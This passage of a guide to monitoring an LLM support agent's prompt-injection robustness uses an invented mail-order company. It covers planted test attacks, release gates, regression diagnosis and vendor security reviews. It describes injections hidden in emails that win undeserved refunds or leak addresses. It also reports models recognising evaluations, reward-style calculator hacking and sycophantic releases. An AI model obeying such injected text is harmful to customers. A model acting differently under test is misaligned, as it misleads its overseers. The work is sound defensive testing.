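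Even very large samples can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that this result could rule out only kinds that occur in at least about 3 replies per 100,000, assuming the search catches every kind that appears ten or more times. They add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million.

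### Planting harmless attacks

A team can measure its detector more directly by sending its own attacks to the live system. These attacks test the monitoring, unlike the 20 live attacks that check whether the test copy is realistic. Suppose the mail-order company plants 50 emails in a month, each with a hidden instruction to add a harmless code word to the reply, and the monitoring flags 43. The detection rate is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 93%. This estimate applies only to attacks like the planted ones.

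Planted test attacks carry risks. An instruction left in a product review could affect the reply to a real customer weeks later. Employees may spend a day investigating a false emergency, and the provider may suspend the company's account if it mistakes the tests for abuse.

As with the 20 live attacks, the company should use only its own accounts and label the emails in its logs. It should choose instructions that do no damage if the agent obeys them, and delete every planted text on a set date. One person outside the review team should hold the list, so that reviewers treat the emails normally but that person can call off an investigation at once.

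### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of live measurement is that it avoids relying on tests, which models may recognise and respond to differently, a concern raised by Rao and colleagues. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Across six groups of ordinary tests, it classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

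That experiment measured whether the model could recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show how often the model raises the question in its reasoning unprompted. In tests of whether a model would scheme against its developers, GPT-5.2's private reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI writes elsewhere that such awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests. A clean red-team run could therefore partly reflect the model recognising the test from its invented customers and tidy database.

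Williams and colleagues studied a more realistic way to test models, which they call deployment simulation. They take a real conversation, remove everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Judges then look for misbehaviour in the replies. GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's difficult prompts. But it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, when the real figure was 35.2. Overall, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Williams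 and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service that they think can be fixed.

The mail-order company could replay last month's emails to a new model in the same way, but it would have to simulate the refund tool and the order database. Williams and colleagues faced this problem with coding agents and used another model to simulate the tools. A checking model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, near the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The company's equivalent would be a copy of the order database as it stood when each email arrived.

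### What privacy and the provider hide

All these methods depend on stored conversations, but there are good reasons not to store or read everything. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treats false alarms as an ethical matter. At the larger shop, a stranger would read the emails of about 1,000 honest customers a month because a detector wrongly flagged them. A company can limit the intrusion by removing names and addresses before review, restricting who can open the full text, and deleting that text after a set time while keeping the counts. But if it deletes May's emails before the end of June, it can't run the new filter on them.

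Privacy limits also affect which conversations a published rate covers. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. The rates in the table above therefore come from a different kind of use than the support agent's.

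A company that builds on another firm's model usually can't see the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's judges used to detect misbehaviour such as lying about tools. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour rates from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.5 on average when the judges saw the reasoning and 3.1 when they didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI cautions that these old, voluntarily shared conversations may not trigger the failures that occur in current use, so a company with its own emails should prefer those.

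The company also can't see attacks on the provider's other customers. A fraudster may have tried the same email on a hundred shops before sending it to this one. Providers have begun to publish some of what they find. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary and covers what models do wrong, so a shop would still need to hear about a new refund fraud from other sources, such as its payment company or other retailers.

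## Finding the cause of a change and acting on it

In the invented example, successful attacks on the support agent rose from 14 in September to 31 in October, out of 1,200 attempts each month. That is above the control chart's limit of 26, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. In the same week in early October, the company had switched to its provider's newer model and rewritten the system prompt. It had tested the new version only with the nightly set of 60 attacks, which is far too small to detect a doubling of such a low rate.

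### Confirming the rise

Somebody should first read the transcripts of the 31 successful attempts, which takes about an hour. Suppose she confirms that 28 obtained an undeserved refund and three got the agent to disclose another customer's address. The company cuts off the agent's access to other customers' records the same day, without waiting for a diagnosis. It keeps an unaltered copy of the October version for testing, so that the emergency fix doesn't complicate the search for the cause.

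The team then has the current judge rescore the September transcripts. If it still finds 14 successes, a change in the judge doesn't explain the rise.

Next, the team reruns the frozen set on both versions in the same week. A result high enough to raise an alarm is probably a little high by luck, so the October version may fail somewhat less often the second time even if the rise is real. The team also reruns the September version because something outside both versions may have changed. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison describes how Anthropic updated the software that serves its models in August 2025 and made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, until it reversed the update. If the September version now also fails about 30 times, neither the new model nor the new instructions can be the main cause.

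### Varying one thing at a time

Suppose the two versions again give 14 and 31. The team now builds the two mixed versions and attacks those as well.

| Successes per 1,200 attempts (invented) | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 14 | 15 |
| New model | 29 | 31 |

Changing the model adds 15 successes under the old instructions and 16 under the new ones. Changing the instructions adds only one or two, well within chance. The new model is the likely cause, so restoring the old system prompt would fix almost nothing. The four runs cost €960 at the invented price, and each comparison uses all 4,800 attempts. There were 60 successes with the new model and 29 with the old one, compared with 46 under the new instructions and 43 under the old ones.

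Suppose instead that the new model had given 16 successes with the old instructions and 31 with the new ones. Each change alone would then be nearly harmless, but the two together would add 17 successes, an effect statisticians call an interaction. A team that had tested each change separately on the September version would have approved both. The interaction could happen if the new instructions told the agent to carry out every request in an email, and only the new model took that literally enough to include hidden requests. The company could then keep the new model and rewrite that one sentence.

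The interaction is the effect of the new instructions on the new model minus their effect on the old one. Here it is (31 − 16) − (15 − 14) = 14, compared with 1 in the table. The standard error of this estimate is twice that of the average effect of either change, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many attempts as detecting an average effect of the same size.

In June 2026, Anthropic published results suggesting that the effect of a system prompt depends on the model. It tested how often its models responded appropriately throughout long conversations about suicide and self-harm, both without a system prompt and with the one from its own chat service. The prompt raised Fable 5's score from 58% to 96%, Opus 4.8's from 61% to 85% and Sonnet 4.6's from 74% to 82%, so the model that scored lowest without the prompt scored highest with it. The exact ranking is uncertain because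 the margins of error are as wide as 14 points and the models may not have received identical prompts. Even so, a company that uses Fable 5 with its own system prompt can't assume it will score 96%.

### When several things changed

Users complained in March and April 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

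- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a limit on the length of replies to the system prompt. It removed the limit on April 20.

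Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked like one vague decline, which Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce. The length limit went live on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, which made the model an obvious possible cause. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of tests. In one of these tests, the prompt change lowered scores by 3% on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the new model hadn't caused that drop.

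Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical, since three changes give eight versions and six give 64. A team can instead undo half of the changes, see whether the problem remains, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. This finds a single cause quickly but can point to the wrong one when two changes interact.

Sometimes the change that caused a problem was never recorded. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update had accidentally restored discarded instructions. Grok's developers used ablation to identify the lines responsible, including an instruction to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours before they switched the chatbot off to repair it. A team should therefore compare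 the full text its software sent to the model before and after the problem began, since the approved prompt file may look unchanged.

### Choosing a response

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the earlier version | Quick, with known results | Loses the benefits of the update, and may be impossible |
| Tighten a filter | Quick, and needs no change to the model | Blocks more honest email, and attackers adapt |
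| Remove a tool or permission | Works whatever the attacker writes | Employees have to do that work |
| Require confirmation | Can stop a harmful action just before it happens | Adds delay, and busy employees approve too much |
| Retrain the model | Can reduce the weakness itself | Slow, and usually impossible with a rented model |
| Accept the risk | Sensible when losses are small | Easily becomes permanent |

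The two-by-two table makes the first option more attractive, because the company can return to the old model and keep its new instructions, a combination that had 15 successes.

Companies often need more than one fix. Zang's *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* describes a customer of the testing company Promptfoo whose agent resisted 94% of prompt injections on GPT-4o but only 71% on GPT-4.1. The newer model followed instructions more literally, including those hidden in documents. The customer added a filter on the agent's output, restricted its tools and rewrote its system prompt. Zang doesn't report what share of injections the repaired agent resisted, so it isn't clear how well the fixes worked or which mattered most.

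If the company accepts the risk, it should name the person responsible and set an end date. For example, the head of customer service might accept up to €1,300 a month in fraudulent refunds until January 31. That is the most the company would lose if it faced 500 attacks a month, 31 in 1,200 succeeded and each success took €100. On February 1, somebody has to renew the acceptance or fix the problem.

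Anthropic accepted a documented regression in resistance to injection attacks when it released Opus 4.8 in May 2026. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts, up from 2.34% for Opus 4.7. With additional safeguards, the rates were 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.43% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic judged this a better balance between resisting attacks and not wrongly flagging harmless content.

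According to the summary of its technical report, safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. This was true for browsing, where Opus 4.8 with safeguards did better than Opus 4.7 (0.5% against 4.2%). But when the models operated a computer through its screen, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 5.11% of the time even with safeguards, compared with 0.61% for Opus 4.7. A customer with that kind of agent had good reason to delay the upgrade. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Anthropic's API doesn't include those safeguards, so a company that builds its own agent has to plan for the higher rates without them.

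The next model, Opus 5, regained most of the lost robustness. In July, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 0.56% in the coding test and 0.54% in the computer-use test, both without safeguards. However, the attacker in the coding test had been trained against earlier models, so the rate may be higher with a newer attacker.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Suppose the mail-order company has 50,000 customers and its agent can search all their records. Even if a filter stops 99 out of 100 attacks, the one that gets through could expose every customer. If the lookup tool returns only the record for the order under discussion, a successful attack exposes one customer at most, even though the attack success rate (ASR) might not change.

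Like the €100 limit, this restriction works however the email is worded. Microsoft recommends giving each of an agent's tools only the access it needs. The company could have the refund tool check the order record, reject a second refund for the same order, and pay only to the card used for the purchase. A customer whose card has expired would then need help from an employee. The tool should also cap the total refunded to each account, since the €100 limit applies only to individual payments.

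Filters can also hinder an emergency response. Willison describes an incident in which a safety classifier let a coding agent start a malicious program, then blocked the agent's command to stop it. He favours running such agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no exposed passwords or keys.

Confirmation works only if the employee sees information that is independent of the agent. A hijacked agent may describe a fraudulent payment as a routine refund, so the confirmation screen should show the amount and account directly from the company's records.

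### Release gates

A release gate would have stopped the October version before any customer used it. The company could set these limits:

| Metric | Limit | October version (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed leaks of personal data | None | 3, fails |
| Successes on the frozen set | At most 26 of 1,200 | 31, fails |
| Successes with any one technique | At most 6 of 60 | 11, fails |
| Task completion | A loss of more than 3 points ruled out | Loss of 2.1 points at most, passes |
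| Wrongful refusals | At most 3% | 2.2%, passes |

A gate on quality alone would have approved this version.

The limits have to be close to the system's normal results. Promptfoo's documentation has a sample gate that blocks an update if the attack success rate exceeds 15%, and says the right limit depends on the product. The October version, at 2.6%, would pass that gate, and so would a version with ten times September's rate.

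Somebody has to be able to override the gate, for instance when an update that narrowly fails the delay check also fixes a serious leak. That person shouldn't have built the update or have a deadline that depends on it. Microsoft recommends that both a security team and a business owner approve a model before release, and that the company log their decisions. An override should have a written reason and an end date, like any other accepted risk.

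Testers need the power to stop an update even when it passes every numerical limit. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests looked good and a small trial group of users liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) and went ahead. OpenAI later suspected that several training changes, each beneficial by itself, had together caused the problem.

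OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm. The rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour, even when the metrics look good.

Gates can fail in other ways:

- **The team sets the limit after seeing the result.** If it sees 31 successes and then decides that 35 are acceptable, the gate has no effect. The team should record the limits before the run, along with the method of calculation.
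- **An average hides a bad category.** TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of direct injections but 3.77% of indirect ones. In a test with nine direct attacks for each indirect one, the average would be 0.42%, which says little about an agent that reads strangers' email.
- **The score makes a large change look small.** VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's robustness score for known attacks through connected services fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, yet GPT-5.5 would still pass a gate set at 95%.
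- **A patch fits only the test.** A filter rule against the exact phrases in the frozen set could bring its ASR to zero while a reworded attack still works. The gate should therefore include the fresh set too.

Even a thorough gate can miss failures that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic tested its length limit for several weeks before release and found no decline. It now plans broader tests for each model, trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. Gradual release is better at catching common quality problems than weaknesses to rare attacks. If the mail-order company sent 5% of its email to the October version for a month, that version would receive about 25 attacks and probably withstand them all.

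### When the old model is no longer available

The company can return to the old model only while the provider still offers it. If the provider withdraws it on November 30, the company can't restore it or rerun the top row of the two-by-two table after that date. It can still compare the old and new instructions on the new model, but its only evidence about the old model will be stored results.

The company should therefore record the withdrawal date of every model it uses and test the replacement while both are available. It should also keep a second model ready, perhaps from another provider, and put it through the same gate. If neither replacement passes in time, the agent can draft replies while employees issue the refunds. A company that runs an openly published model on its own computers can keep the old version indefinitely, but it must maintain and secure that version itself.

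### Closing the loop

In the invented case, the company returns to the old model on October 22 and uses the remaining weeks to restrict the lookup and refund tools. It then retests the new model with these restrictions. The model still tries to follow the attacker's instructions in 30 of 1,200 attempts, but only four undeserved refunds go through and no addresses leak. The new version passes the gate and goes live on November 18, although the model itself is no better at resisting attacks than it was in October.

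The team adds the three address attacks and the most successful refund attacks to its frozen set. It keeps the original 1,200 attempts as a separate series, because adding attacks chosen for their success would make the next month's results look worse. It also retests the fix by repeating each new attack many times and trying variations of the attack.

The incident record should give the dates when the fault went live, the team noticed it, the company contained it and a retest confirmed the repair. If the October version went live on October 6 and lost access to other customers' records on October 20, employees have two weeks of real email to search for disclosed addresses. They have to search email up to October 22 for undeserved refunds, because the old model didn't return until then.

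## Answering a customer's security review

The records that help a company repair its agent can also help it win customers. Suppose the mail-order company has begun selling its support agent to other shops, and a university (also invented) wants the agent to handle refunds for its campus shop. The agent would read students' emails and pay out money, so the university's security staff review the company before the university signs a contract. Their questionnaire arrives on September 28, eight days before the update that made the agent easier to attack.

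### How a review runs

A common security questionnaire is the *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT) from EDUCAUSE, a US association for technology in higher education. The form usually reaches the supplier's sales staff, who can answer little of it. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* recommends that the people who know the product best fill it in, so several people may work on it.

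A reviewer at the university then compares each answer with the one the university wants. If an explanation is missing, the reviewer can add notes and send the form back, as EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* describes. The final score depends on the university's policies and on how much risk it will accept, so two universities can score the same answers differently.

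Reviews normally come before a purchase, but according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education*, a university can request a completed form at any time. The University of Massachusetts requires one from every supplier of AI or machine-learning products. However, *HECVAT 4.0*, a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells review software, reports that 63% of institutions have no formal process for managing supplier risks.

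A supplier spends an estimated 20 to 40 hours on each questionnaire, according to stateofai.pages.dev, a consultant's website, though the figure comes from companies that sell help with questionnaires.

Large buyers often add 20 to 40 questions about AI before they renew a contract, according to stateofai.pages.dev's *When a Customer Sends You an AI Questionnaire*. A supplier may then have to answer questions about an AI feature that didn't exist when it signed the original contract.

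EDUCAUSE expects suppliers to update their answers at least once a year, which is not often enough for an agent whose model changes every few months. EDUCAUSE closed its shared index of completed HECVATs in July 2025, by which time many of the forms were out of date.

### What the questionnaires cover

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security frameworks, has written some of the most detailed questions about AI. Its *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) describes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) as a framework of controls, meaning policies, procedures and technical measures. A companion questionnaire, AI-CAIQ, turns the controls into questions. In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026) counts 247 controls and 320 questions. The Alliance released the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* in June 2026, with a section in which suppliers justify their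 answers with evidence.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) cover companies that build products on models, as the mail-order company does. These controls matter most for monitoring:

| Control | What it requires | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing (AIS-05) | A testing strategy, with criteria for accepting upgrades and new versions | Tests for prompt injection and data leaks, with tracked results and repairs |
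| Input and output validation (AIS-09, AIS-10) | Filters against attacks and unwanted behaviour | Regular red teaming that leads to improvements |
| Security metrics (AIS-03) | Technical and operational metrics | Whether the metrics affect decisions about releases |
| Continuous monitoring (MDS-10) | Detection of sudden shifts in performance | Whether customers can see the results |
| Departures from the baseline (CCC-07) | Detection, with prompt notification | Whether alarms go off when the auditor simulates bad answers |
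| Change agreements (CCC-05) | Customers' authorisation for changes that directly affect them | Whether customers can reject, defer or disable an update |
| Penetration testing (TVM-07) | Periodic attacks by independent testers | Coverage of prompt injection, and the repair of every finding |

None of these controls sets a minimum number of attempts or a maximum attack success rate (ASR), so a supplier could probably claim to do regular red teaming based on 20 attempts a year. The guidelines also contain mistakes. The audit steps for the control on model documentation describe how to verify digital signatures, and the same steps appear again under the control on signing models.

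A separate document, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), covers model developers. Auditors should find documentation of changes since the previous version and evidence that the developer retests a model after repairing it. The mail-order company needs both from its provider because it can't inspect the model itself.

Banks, healthcare companies and other large firms often use the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation. It comes in three sizes, with 128, 627 and 1,936 questions according to stateofai.pages.dev. The 2024 edition added a section on AI, according to *SIG 2024* by Mitratech, a software company that licenses the questionnaire. This section covers reliability, accuracy, resilience, safety, privacy and fairness, and draws on NIST's framework for managing AI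 risks.

Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook Updates* (2025) announced an edition for September 19, 2025 that adds references to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Mitratech's *SIG 2026*, that edition added no new domains but concentrates on third-party AI and supply chains. In March, Shared Assessments (2026) replaced the Excel workbook with an online version, SIG EV, that keeps the same content. A supplier can therefore reuse its answers from the 2026 workbook if they are still true.

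The HECVAT is at version 4.1.6. SaltyCloud counts 321 questions, 32 of them about AI. Suppliers answer the AI questions only if they have AI features or plan to add some within 12 months. UpGuard (2026) reproduces this screening question in its checklist. The questions on language models cover limits on the model's default privileges, restrictions on its tools, and human approval of sensitive actions. Others ask whether the supplier can switch AI features off quickly and whether it logs what they do. According to HECVAT Pro's *Change Management*, the section on changes covers the process for notifying customers of security changes.

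SaltyCloud's summary of the AI part mentions no question about attack success rates. But the form requires an explanation for both "yes" and "no" answers, so a supplier with test results can include them there.

Some questionnaires cover model versions. ProcessUnity, which sells software for supplier reviews, added eight AI controls to its questionnaire in March 2026. One of the questions is whether the supplier has a process "to log all AI model versions", with auditable records of the changes.

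### Turning monitoring records into evidence

Buyers increasingly want evidence as well as yes-or-no answers. The American Civil Liberties Union sends its suppliers the *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), which has columns for yes and no but also requires them to indicate what evidence supports each answer. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) goes further, requiring suppliers to replace generic claims about testing with an account of how they test and what they found. Suppliers who write "human in the loop" must name a specific role, control or piece of evidence.

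The mail-order company already has most of what these buyers want. Its release gate contains criteria for accepting a new version. Its control charts show that it looks for departures from a baseline. Its monitoring caught 43 of 50 planted attacks, which shows how well it detects them. A repair ticket, followed by a repeat of the attack that no longer succeeds, is good evidence that red teaming leads to improvements.

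For the red-team results themselves, the company should send the following:

| What to send | What the buyer can judge from it |
|---|---|
| System version and dated model name | Whether the results describe the product on offer |
| Dates of the run | How old the results are |
| Attack types and where the attacks came from | Whether the testers tried injections as well as jailbreaks, and new attacks as well as known ones |
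| Number of goals, and attempts at each | How persistent the simulated attacker was |
| Safeguards in place | Whether the customer will have the same protection |
| The judge and its error rates | How many successes the judge may have missed |
| Counts and intervals, by severity | How uncertain the rate is, and what the attacks achieved |
| Task completion and wrongful refusals | Whether the agent stays safe by turning honest customers away |
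| Earlier results on the frozen set | Whether the latest run was unusually good |
| Open findings, with repair dates | Which weaknesses the customer would be accepting |
| Events that trigger a retest | When the results will stop being valid |

If the company lacks one of these, it should say so. Purdue University accepts a description of a planned procedure, provided the supplier explains how it will check that the procedure works.

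Results from the model's developer can go in an appendix, but they describe the model without this company's tools, data and instructions. According to stateofai.pages.dev, the most common way to deflect these questions is to claim that the product inherits its security from the model provider, but the provider can't have tested whether a forwarded delivery notice gets this agent to pay a refund.

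### Two answers to the same question

Suppose the university asks how the company tests its agent against prompt injection. A weak answer would be: "Our red team found no successful attacks." A better one would read like this (all the details are invented):

> Between September 14 and 18, 2026, we replayed 900 stored prompt injections and 300 stored jailbreaks against version 4.2 of the agent, running on our provider's model of June 2. We made 10 attempts at each of 120 goals. Fourteen of the 1,200 attempts succeeded (1.2%, 95% interval 0.7% to 2.0% if attempts are independent), reaching 6 of the goals. All 14 were injections that obtained an undeserved refund of at most €100, and none disclosed personal data. The mail filter and the payment limit were on, as they will be for you. A model judge flagged 38 attempts, and an employee read those and confirmed 14. The judge catches about 90% of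 known successes, so it may have missed one or two. The same attacks succeeded 12 times in July and 16 times in August. In September the agent completed 92% of 500 ordinary requests and wrongly refused 2%. In August we repaired a filter that ignored white text, and 60 new variations of the white-text attack then failed. The one open finding is that the refund tool doesn't check for earlier refunds on the same order, which we will fix by November 20. We repeat the test every month and before any change of model, tools, instructions or filters.

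The weak answer doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were only 20, the true success rate could be as high as 14%, more than ten times the rate in the better answer. The weak answer would also be false for this company, but it looks safer to a hurried reviewer because zero is less than 14.

The better answer gives the university enough detail to calculate the injection success rate itself. All the successes were injections, so injections succeeded 1.6% of the time (14 of 900), and including the 300 jailbreaks lowered the headline rate. The interval holds only "if attempts are independent". If attempts at the same goal had a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, it would widen to roughly 0.4% to 2.9%. The university can also see that these were stored attacks, so it should ask for results from the fresh set as well.

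The answer stops describing the live product on October 6, when the company switches models and rewrites the system prompt. If the review is still open, the company should tell the university the same day that the September figures no longer apply, then send the October results when it has them. Those results will be worse, but otherwise the university would be using the old agent's results to decide whether to buy the new one.

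### The buyer's follow-up questions

A form gives the buyer a first impression, and follow-up questions are often more revealing. The university's reviewer could ask:

- Is the version you tested the one we will use, with the same tools and filters?
- Does your rate count attempts or goals, and how many tries did the attacker have?
- Did anyone adapt the attacks to this agent, or did you only replay known ones?
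- What is the worst thing that a successful attack achieved?
- Can you show us one finding from its discovery through to the retest?
- What would make you withdraw this answer?

A supplier can't easily bluff when asked to follow one finding through, because that requires dated records from several people. HITRUST, which certifies security programmes, lists a related question in *What Should You Require from AI Vendors*. It asks how suppliers check that their controls work, which a policy document can't show. The question about withdrawing the answer is adapted from VentureBeat, which noted that Anthropic had published conditions under which its safety conclusions about a model would no longer hold, and recommends that buyers ask every supplier of agents for something similar.

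Some weak answers are easy to spot. They give a percentage without a count, give a date from before the current model came out, or describe the chatbot when the customer is buying an agent with tools. EDUCAUSE points out that sales literature is no substitute for a security review. A year of perfect results is also worth questioning, because the attacks used in testing may be out of date.

Reviewers should also avoid rewarding an answer just because it is "yes". A supplier that answers "no, but we will start monthly tests in January, and here is the plan" gives the buyer more useful information than one that ticks "yes" and attaches nothing.

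Some reviewers now use AI to help them. In August, EDUCAUSE (2026) held a webinar on using it to analyse HECVAT answers and draft follow-up questions, while acknowledging that some people doubt its reliability. AI could certainly find missing dates and denominators, but a dishonest supplier could hide instructions for the reviewer's AI in its answers.

#### Comparing two suppliers

Suppose a rival supplier reports an ASR of 0.3%. The university can't conclude that the rival's agent is safer, because the two companies may have run very different tests.

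The university could run its own test. It would write one set of goals that both agents can carry out, give the same attacker the same number of tries against each agent, and use one judge for all the results. At the invented price of €0.20 per email, 380 attempts would cost €76 per supplier. With ten attempts per goal, a test of that size can distinguish an ASR of 2% from one of 10%, but not 1% from 2%. The university should therefore ignore small differences in ASR and look at what the successful attacks achieved.

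VentureBeat suggests commissioning an independent red team before deployment, and checking a supplier's claims against independent results for 30 days before expanding use. The red team is the useful part, because a vulnerable agent could get through the 30 days without a successful attack. If 50 real attacks reached the campus shop's agent in that time and each had a 1.2% chance of succeeding, there would be a 55% chance that none succeeded.

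### How much to disclose

The better answer gives the customer more information than many suppliers would like. They hold back for three main reasons: details could help attackers, a written list of weaknesses could become evidence in a lawsuit, and honest figures could make them look worse than a rival that discloses none.

The last of these worries has some basis. VentureBeat compared what the large developers had published by February 2026. Anthropic gave attack success rates for Opus 4.6 by type of task and number of attempts, with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google described Gemini 3's improvement over earlier models without giving absolute rates. A buyer skimming the three would have found an alarming attack success rate of 78.6% for Anthropic and nothing similar for the others. Yet VentureBeat also reported that when Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2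 independently, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations with several turns.

OpenAI has since published failure rates for prompt injections, which narrows the gap in disclosure between developers. Smaller suppliers still have an incentive to withhold their figures, but buyers can change that. VentureBeat advises buyers to count missing figures against a supplier when they score its risk. If buyers penalise only the suppliers that report failures, they will soon receive fewer reports.

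How much an answer helps attackers depends on which details it includes. A fraudster could use the exact text of an attack that still works, or the settings of a filter. The number of attempts and the general types of attack are not useful to them, since anyone attacking an email agent will try hidden instructions anyway. Secrecy also protects less than suppliers tend to hope. Nasr and colleagues usually beat a defence that relied on a secret check, even when they didn't know about the check.

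Both candid and misleading answers carry legal risk. If a fraudster exploits a weakness the company had listed as open, a customer's lawyer will point to the list. But if the company wrote that no attacks had succeeded while its records showed 14, the lawyer will have a much easier case. A company can reduce its exposure by stating exactly what it tested and when, and by promising only repairs it can finish on time. The company's lawyer should read the answer before it goes out, particularly if a salesperson has edited it.

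The usual compromise is to give a summary to anyone who asks and the full report only to serious buyers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The summary could contain counts, dates and severity levels, while the full report adds techniques and open findings. Both sides should agree on whether the buyer may put the report into an AI tool.

Some buyers can't promise to keep a supplier's answers confidential. On the Educause Security Discussion mailing list (2018), the chief information officer of Oakland University wrote that once her university started telling suppliers it couldn't guarantee this, they stopped submitting anything, and the university tried to review the suppliers later, outside the purchasing process. This is one person's account from years ago, but the same problem would apply to an AI supplier's list of open weaknesses.

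In such cases, the company could show the report on a shared screen without handing over a copy. It could have an outside tester confirm the summary in a signed letter. It could also let the university attack a test copy of the agent, which would give the university its own results and less need for the company's. Publishing a completed AI-CAIQ in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, or earning a certificate such as AIUC-1, can reduce repeated questions but won't replace the details of a particular version.

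### What to put in the contract

An accurate answer in September doesn't oblige the company to tell anyone what happens in October. The contract has to do that. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* include a check that buyers have written their audit requirements into purchasing policies and contracts. The AI Controls Matrix also lists subjects that a service agreement must cover, including change management, monitoring, incident communication and the right to audit. It leaves the numbers to the two parties. The university and the company might agree on these (invented) terms:

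| Subject | Term | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, with test results for the old and new versions | The company may get less notice from its own provider |
| Version pinning | The university may stay on the old version for 90 days | Ends early if the provider withdraws the model |
| Emergency repairs | The company may act at once and must explain the same day | The company could label ordinary changes as emergencies |
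| Retests | Monthly, and before any change of model, tools, instructions or filters | Stored attacks become less informative, so the tests must include fresh ones |
| Incident notice | Within 24 hours of confirming that an attacker could obtain students' data | Doesn't cover attacks that nobody notices |
| The university's own tests | Twice a year, on a test copy | The model provider may mistake the tests for abuse unless somebody warns it |

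The emergency clause is necessary because the other two protections against unwanted changes can block or delay an urgent fix. A customer that can refuse every update, as the matrix's control on change agreements provides, can also refuse a security fix. If the university had been a customer in October, with a right to 30 days' notice of every change, the company could not have cut off the agent's access to other customers' records on October 20, the day it confirmed the leaks.

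The incident clause also needs careful wording. The three address leaks in October happened in a red-team run, and nobody knew yet whether a real attacker had used the same trick. If the contract had defined an incident as a confirmed theft, the company could have said nothing for weeks while it searched old emails. Under the wording in the table, it would have had to notify the university by October 21. The clause should cover breaches at the model provider too, since the matrix requires companies to report relevant breaches in their supply chain.

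The university could require an investigation and a retest when a result crosses the control chart's limit of 26, using attacks and a judge that the company can't change without telling the university. This would be better than adding a maximum ASR, such as 1.2%, which an unchanged agent that averages 14 successes in 1,200 attempts would exceed in nearly half of all months by chance alone. A fixed limit would also give the company a reason to choose easier attacks.

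These terms would have required the company to test the October version against the old one before moving the university to it. That comparison would have shown 31 successes against 14, and the university could have stayed on the old model. At renewal, the university should request the result of every monthly run since it signed, so that the company can't leave out October.

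## What certificates and legal duties add

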